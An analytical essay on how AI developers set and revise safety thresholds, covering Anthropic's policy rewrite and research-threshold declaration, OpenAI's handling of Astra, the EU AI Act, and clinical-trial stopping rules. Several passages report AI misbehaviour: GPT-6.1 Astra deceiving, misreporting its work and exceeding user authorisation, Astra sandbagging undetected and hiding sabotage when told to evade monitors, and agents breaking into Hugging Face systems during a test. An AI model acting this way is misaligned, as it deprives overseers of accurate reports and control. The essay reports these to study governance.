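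In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it continues to develop and release its models. It also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates that it says are not hard commitments. If Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its models add little to the risk that others already create, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

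Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused and others didn't, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous as well. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the entry-level researcher threshold required assessments "that are more subjective than we would like".

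Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. They said employees had described the policy as binding, and that people had relied on it, including in deciding where to work. They argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite its commitment whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's defenders could reply that the exception for competitors had always made the pause conditional, and that the company had always expected to revise the policy. Williams and Freund accept that the pause was conditional but say that Anthropic let people believe it was binding.

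Anthropic didn't use the exception, which weakens it as a defence. In the second version, the exception applied only if a competitor was passing one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic instead removed the implied pause, which left it free to go ahead whether or not a competitor was doing so.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They value the Risk Reports and the new policy's greater honesty, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their policies without adding any transparency.

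Whether a doubtful promise is worth keeping depends on how it changes the consequences of breaking it. Williams and Freund note that the old commitment raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. In the earlier example, a promise that couldn't have secured a year's pause could still have secured one of ten weeks. Anthropic could have promised a limited pause that it could sustain even if its competitors carried on. Williams and Freund suggest other modest commitments that it could have made alone, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

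By the standard of the central banks, version 3.0 was partly a response to what Anthropic had learned and partly a way to escape its commitment. Anthropic had learned that it couldn't tell when a model crossed the lower research threshold, and that the strongest security was harder to achieve than it had hoped. The failure of governments to regulate may also have surprised it. But it had anticipated competition, since both earlier versions had a clause about it. And unlike the central banks, Anthropic removed the part of its promise that would have been most burdensome. The threshold's ambiguity was a reason to write a clearer one, but it didn't justify dropping the action attached to it.

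### The research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic reached its remaining research threshold nine months later, by its own account. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 2 November, the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. In a system card dated 9 November, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

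These findings are compatible, because by then the policy covered progress that Anthropic expected as well as progress it had observed. The baseline had also changed, from the pace of progress in 2018–2024 to the fastest sustained pace the company had achieved without much help from AI. This is a sensible way to isolate AI's contribution, but it can make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI hadn't caused its speedup in 2025, and if that faster pace counts towards the baseline, later progress has to be twice as fast as that to reach the threshold.

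Outsiders disagreed about when the threshold was crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from METR's published findings that the threshold had been crossed by November.

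Few outsiders could settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

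The declaration somewhat supports Anthropic's argument about incentives. With no pause required, the company declared the threshold met based on a forecast, nine days before its shares began trading. But it was also under pressure from METR's findings, and American companies can face lawsuits if they mislead investors in a prospectus. Either could explain the announcement even if the policy had not changed.

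The threshold required little of Anthropic once the company had reached it. The policy commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, which include recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and doing ambitious security research. These measures are useful, but none stops the company from training or releasing a more capable model.

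Even so, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used some of the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

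Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and the policy did not require it. The delay is good evidence that a company can restrain itself without a binding threshold. It is also evidence that a six-week delay was tolerable enough for Anthropic to have promised it in advance. The company decides when a voluntary pause ends, and outsiders have no written condition to check that decision against. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Amodei doesn't say there what evidence would convince him.

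The pressure to continue after reaching a threshold may grow, because shareholders now have an interest in how long each delay lasts. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

### Tests for a legitimate revision

A company must be able to change its thresholds, because tests become saturated and some early definitions turn out to be useless. Outsiders can ask how it made the change, though they can't know its motives.

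An organization's reasons for changing a threshold are more convincing if it gives them before the threshold is near. The Fed partly did so in December 2013, when unemployment was about 7%, by saying that it would keep rates low well after unemployment fell below 6.5%. Anthropic did not do so in February 2026, when it dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after its most difficult finding on that threshold. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks, but it doesn't require them to do so before their models are near a threshold.

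A waiting period would prevent a company from changing a rule just in time to avoid it. If weaker rules had to wait 90 days to take effect, while stricter ones applied at once, the old research threshold would have remained in force until 25 May 2026. Anthropic would have had to decide whether Mythos Preview, its April model, could do the work of an entry-level researcher and, if so, explain in writing how it had controlled the risks. The disadvantage is that a company would have to follow a bad rule for three more months, though this is fairly minor if the rule is merely too strict.

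Outside consent is stronger because it takes the decision away from those who gain from it. The Bank of England could drop its unemployment threshold, but it couldn't change its 2% inflation target, which the government sets. Anthropic's closest equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that the Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but that the seven founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. Requiring the Trust's consent would make a hasty change harder, but a regulator would be more independent.

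The company can also publish the old rule's result alongside the new one's for a while. Anyone could do this for the central banks, because unemployment figures kept coming out. It was briefly possible for Anthropic, whose staff survey on Mythos Preview still asked about replacing entry-level researchers and engineers, but the company had dropped the question by June. If it had kept asking, readers could have seen whether later models would have crossed the threshold it had removed.

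Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each safety goal that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal was to find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. The archive shows that Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and reported finishing on 6 October 2026. A similar archive for thresholds would also need to record the result that each new model would have received under the old rule.

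### Whether a panel only promises less

A judged panel never promises to stop at a certain score, so it can't break that promise. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and the Bank of England kept rates low on the basis of judgement, and both decisions were at least as cautious as the rules required. But neither gave anyone much to rely on beforehand. A competitor that would pause if Anthropic did needs to know when Anthropic will pause, and so does a government planning its own response.

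A company that uses a panel can still make promises about its procedure, such as consulting an outside reviewer, publishing dissent, or waiting a fixed number of days after a worrying result. It can break these promises too, as Anthropic did when it finished its tests three days late, but it has less reason to, because they are much easier to keep than a promise to pause indefinitely. They are also less valuable, because a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

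A company that uses a panel therefore avoids breaking promises mostly by promising less. This is better than setting a threshold that nobody expects the company to respect, since a false assurance may stop others from preparing. But it is worse if the company would have kept the stronger promise at least some of the time. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that it might have kept such a promise, at least when that required only a short pause.

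## Designs that combine thresholds with judgement

A developer can use both a threshold and a panel, and decide beforehand which takes precedence, rather than rely only on a threshold it may later abandon or a panel that commits it to very little. Regulators, medical researchers and AI companies have tried several such arrangements, which differ mainly in what happens when the threshold and the judges disagree.

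### A presumption that a provider can rebut

The EU's AI Act uses a fixed threshold to decide when a provider has to argue that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has these capabilities if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Unless the provider successfully argues otherwise, the model counts as posing systemic risk. The provider can still release it, but has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

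Before training starts, a developer can work out whether a model will cross the threshold. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per token for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. With 15 trillion tokens, the same model would need about 9 × 10²⁴ and stay under the threshold.

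The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the classification stands. The Act does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

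The Commission can also extend the classification to a general-purpose model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered users. The Act doesn't weight these criteria, so this part of the decision works as a judged panel. A provider that disagrees can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

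This arrangement suits a measure like computing power, which is easy to count but becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as training methods change. The threshold covers most large models without a debate, and people examine the exceptions. If a new method produced a very capable model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the Commission could designate it without a change in the law.

However, the procedure will probably correct more false alarms than misses. A provider whose harmless model crosses the threshold has lawyers, test results and a good reason to object. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, its provider has good reason to stay quiet, and outsiders may not know enough to report it. The procedure also can't cover a specialised model, such as one trained only on biological sequences, if that model doesn't count as general-purpose.

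As the best models improve, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations will also cover more and more models that fall well short of them, and a rebuttal meant for exceptional cases could become routine. The Act allows the Commission to prevent this by raising the threshold.

### A boundary that advises a committee

In large clinical trials, a data monitoring committee reviews the results while the trial is running. Its members are usually doctors and statisticians who are independent of the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial. They can recommend stopping the trial early if a treatment is clearly helping or harming people.

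Each additional check raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect. If the committee checked five times at the usual 5% significance level, it would wrongly find a difference between two equally good treatments about 14% of the time. Statisticians therefore set a stopping boundary before the trial starts. Under a common version, devised by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, the observed effect must be at least 4.56 times its standard error for the trial to stop at the first of five checks, but only 2.04 times at the last.

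The boundary is advisory, and one committee had good reason to disregard it. *Be skeptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003) describes AML12, a British trial that compared four courses of chemotherapy with five in people with acute myeloid leukaemia. In an early analysis, the fifth course seemed to cut the odds of death by 53%, enough to cross the boundary. The committee thought one more course was very unlikely to help that much and recommended continuing the trial. By the time the trial had 1,078 patients, the benefit had disappeared, and slightly more patients had died in the group given five courses.

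A rough calculation shows why the committee was right to doubt the result. On a logarithmic scale, a 53% cut in the odds is an effect of −0.76. The analysis covered about 65 deaths, which gives a standard error of about 0.25. Suppose the members had been 95% sure beforehand that the true effect was somewhere between a 25% cut and a 34% increase, or roughly zero with a standard deviation of 0.15. Bayes' rule then gives the new result a weight of:

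0.15² / (0.15² + 0.25²) = 0.26

The best estimate becomes −0.76 × 0.26 = −0.20, a cut of about 18%. The boundary accounted for chance but not for what doctors already knew about chemotherapy.

The committee was also taking a risk, because if the benefit had been real, patients given only four courses would have died while the committee waited for more data.

A sponsor can also use judgement to stop a trial before its results cross a boundary. An American trial tested oestrogen in 10,739 postmenopausal women. The treatment was causing strokes and not preventing heart disease, but the results hadn't crossed a boundary when the monitoring committee met in December 2003. The committee's members disagreed about whether to stop the trial. The National Institutes of Health, which sponsored it, ended the treatment two months later.

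These committees are credible when they depart from a boundary because their members have little to gain from either outcome. An AI company that dismissed a bad test result as implausible would be much less credible, even with the same reasoning. The AML12 committee also overruled its boundary to collect more evidence. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to postpone a release and test further, not to go ahead despite the result.

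### Treating an uncertain case as dangerous

A company can decide beforehand to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it can show that the model is below it. Anthropic did this for chemical and biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one trial, people using the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it hadn't established that it had, and it applied the stricter safeguards. It was still treating its models this way when it released Mythos 5.

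The advantage is that saturated tests and ambiguous results no longer favour release. But the company still judges whether it can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, and it has more incentive to conclude that it can if the next set of safeguards is expensive. Anthropic did not extend the default to automated AI research.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive, or a designee, decides. That person also decides whether to accept any risk that remains after safeguards. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The leadership can also act without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. A committee of the board can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

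These rules are clearer than most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that it was generally unclear who had the final decision or a veto. But the Safety Advisory Group is much less independent than a data monitoring committee, because the person it advises picks its members. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which staffs the process, in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

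OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber risk. It had come to this view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

The framework's guideline is to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI applied a milder version to Astra, a model that might be Critical. It paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions.

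In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was responding both to the threshold and to an incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test.

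When the new monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

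This is strong evidence, but reaching the finding still took judgement because one version of the Critical threshold requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the framework doesn't define "many".

OpenAI released Astra two days later, at first restricting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It had concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When the framework came out, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that this phrase could fit any level of danger and so doesn't really set a standard. The criticism seems right. OpenAI described many safeguards and tests of them. In one set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an outsider can't tell what refusal rate would have been too low.

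OpenAI had also expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August it was still promising this update, but two weeks later it judged Astra by the existing definition. The newer Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, did not provide the update, since OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

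The default still led OpenAI to tighten its controls 25 days before it was confident that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for a firm finding, Astra might have spent those weeks in less secure systems. The weakness was that OpenAI had no written test for when the precautions were good enough to proceed.

### An alarm set below the danger level

Google DeepMind tries to avoid last-minute decisions by setting its alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. The gap has to be large enough to give the company time to respond. If a model's score is rising steadily, the alert should be at least this far below the critical level:

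gap = points gained per month × (months between tests + months needed to prepare)

Suppose scores rise by 4 points a month, the company tests every three months, and new safeguards take two months to build. The alert threshold should be at least 20 points below the critical level, so a critical level of 70 would need an alert at 50 or lower.

In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company added safeguards as a precaution while it continued to study whether the model had reached the critical level. An alert can therefore be useful even if the company never determines whether the model reached that level.

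The method fails if progress isn't steady. A new training technique that added 30 points between tests could take a model from 45 to 75, past both levels at once. The method also fails if the company responds to each alert by updating the alert threshold instead of preparing safeguards. Google's framework can allow such updates.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of how the model behaved rather than how capable it was. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar"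 on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

Neither Rai nor Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* mentions a score that the model had to reach. The known criterion describes two kinds of behaviour and compares the model with the previous one. Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing a task, but that the same persistence could lead it to use outside tools when that was unsafe. Someone at OpenAI had to judge how much overstepping to accept.

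The Preparedness Framework's capability thresholds would not have produced this decision, because they concern what a model can do rather than how it behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new "blocking" alignment evaluations, which are tests of behaviour that Astra models must pass before the company makes them widely available to its staff as coding agents. If OpenAI published the pass marks and results for such tests, outsiders could see whether a decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra followed a rule or set a new standard.

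### Separate assessments before a verdict

Companies can also set the procedure in advance and leave the final decision to judgement. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) describes one such design, the mediating assessments protocol. Before looking at a case, the decision-makers list the few questions that matter most. They then have each question assessed separately, preferably by different people, using facts and comparisons with similar cases. They wait until all the scores are in before discussing the case as a whole and using their judgement to reach a verdict.

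The protocol is meant to prevent an early impression from influencing everything else. Someone who already likes a candidate tends to see strengths everywhere, so six scores may reflect only one opinion. The protocol allows intuition only after people have considered the facts.

The idea goes back to Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming general impressions of recruits, which were almost useless for predicting who would become a good soldier. Kahneman had them score six traits one at a time, with factual questions about each. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he also asked them to close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and the intuitive score did just as well as the sum.

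Later research on hiring supports the first part of this result. Sackett and colleagues (2022) estimate that structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. However, this evidence is about interviews, and the case for using the full protocol in company decisions rests mostly on analogy. Interviewers also see hundreds of people in similar jobs, whereas an AI company would compare a new model with only a handful of older ones.

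Astra is a good example of where separate assessments could help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and harder to trick into helping with harmful requests, but also harder to monitor. When OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide acts of sabotage.

These findings affect one another, because a model that can hide bad behaviour may look better aligned than it is. OpenAI regards Astra's alignment as its main protection against harmful behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. If one team had scored the model's alignment and another the monitors' trustworthiness, the decision-makers would have had to reconcile the two scores. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish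 that the model is reliable across settings.

The protocol has an obvious gap, since the decision-makers can approve the release despite six bad scores. Fixed questions make such an approval more conspicuous, at least if the company publishes the scores. A fixed list can also omit a danger that nobody foresaw. The company could allow a late question if it labels it as added after seeing the results.

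### Overrides in one direction

A company can let its judges hold back a model that passed the test, but not release one that failed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the 900 safe ones fail the test.

The judges then review the 830 models that passed. Suppose they catch half of the 20 dangerous ones but hold back a tenth of the 810 safe ones. If they are also allowed to review the 170 flagged models, suppose they clear 54 of the 90 safe ones and 8 of the 80 dangerous ones.

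| What the judges may do | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 90 |
| Only hold back | 10 | 171 |
| Only release | 28 | 36 |
| Either | 18 | 117 |

The one-way override halves the number of dangerous releases but nearly doubles the number of unnecessary delays. Compared with letting judges override in either direction, it prevents 8 dangerous releases but causes 54 more delays. It is therefore the better choice if a dangerous release is more than 6.75 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. For the catastrophes that AI companies' frameworks describe, the ratio is surely much higher.

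The case for a one-way override gets stronger if the judges are under pressure to release. Suppose they mistakenly cleared 20 of the flagged dangerous models instead of 8. Judges who could overrule the test either way would then let through 30 dangerous models, more than the test alone would. A one-way override removes the power to clear flagged models, which such judges are most likely to misuse. People tend to overrule formulas too often, but under a one-way override the unnecessary overrides cause delays rather than dangerous releases.

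The main drawback is that a safe model can fail because the test is broken, and nobody is then allowed to release it. This could happen through a bug in the scoring code, like the one that created a false gap of 48 percentage points. The company should be able to repair the test and run it again, but it needs a safeguard against repairing only the tests whose results it dislikes. It could require an outside evaluator to confirm the fault, apply the repaired test to earlier models, and publish both scores.

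Making a "no" final also puts more pressure on the people who set the cut-off, because executives who know they can't overturn a fail may insist on a cut-off that hardly any model will reach. Judges may also relax once a model has passed the test. If they caught only 2 of the 20 dangerous models that the test missed, while still holding back 81 safe ones, they would add a lot of delay for little protection.

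OpenAI's framework comes close to a one-way rule in one place. The Safety Advisory Group can conclude that a model is below a capability threshold when its automated test results are below their indicative thresholds. If the results are above them, the listed options are to find that the model has crossed the capability threshold or to ask for a deep dive. But the list isn't exhaustive, and the leadership can reject the group's recommendations.

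Another clause lets OpenAI use its judgement to relax the rules. It may lower its required safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit OpenAI's discretion, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, whereas under a strict one-way rule somebody else would decide.

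### What experts want from thresholds

Many experts seem to prefer thresholds that start an investigation over thresholds that decide the outcome. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

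The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and were less opposed to governments doing so alone (−0.42). Most wanted several groups to take part.

They also wanted different thresholds for different purposes. They thought a company should examine a model further before deploying it if the model exceeds a limit on estimated risk (1.49). They widely agreed that computing power shouldn't be used by itself to decide whether a risk is unacceptable, which is compatible with the EU's use of it to create a presumption. One of the questions that divided them most was whether capability thresholds should determine when to pause development. When asked whether thresholds should be quantitative,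 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement.

People in the private sector were less supportive than others of some thresholds that would involve outsiders. They averaged −0.17 on using computing power to select models for further scrutiny, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. They averaged 0.50 on notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

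The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, but some participants questioned this in the comments. Its results also predate all the decisions about Astra, so they don't show what the same experts would think of a company that declares its own model Critical and releases it two days later.
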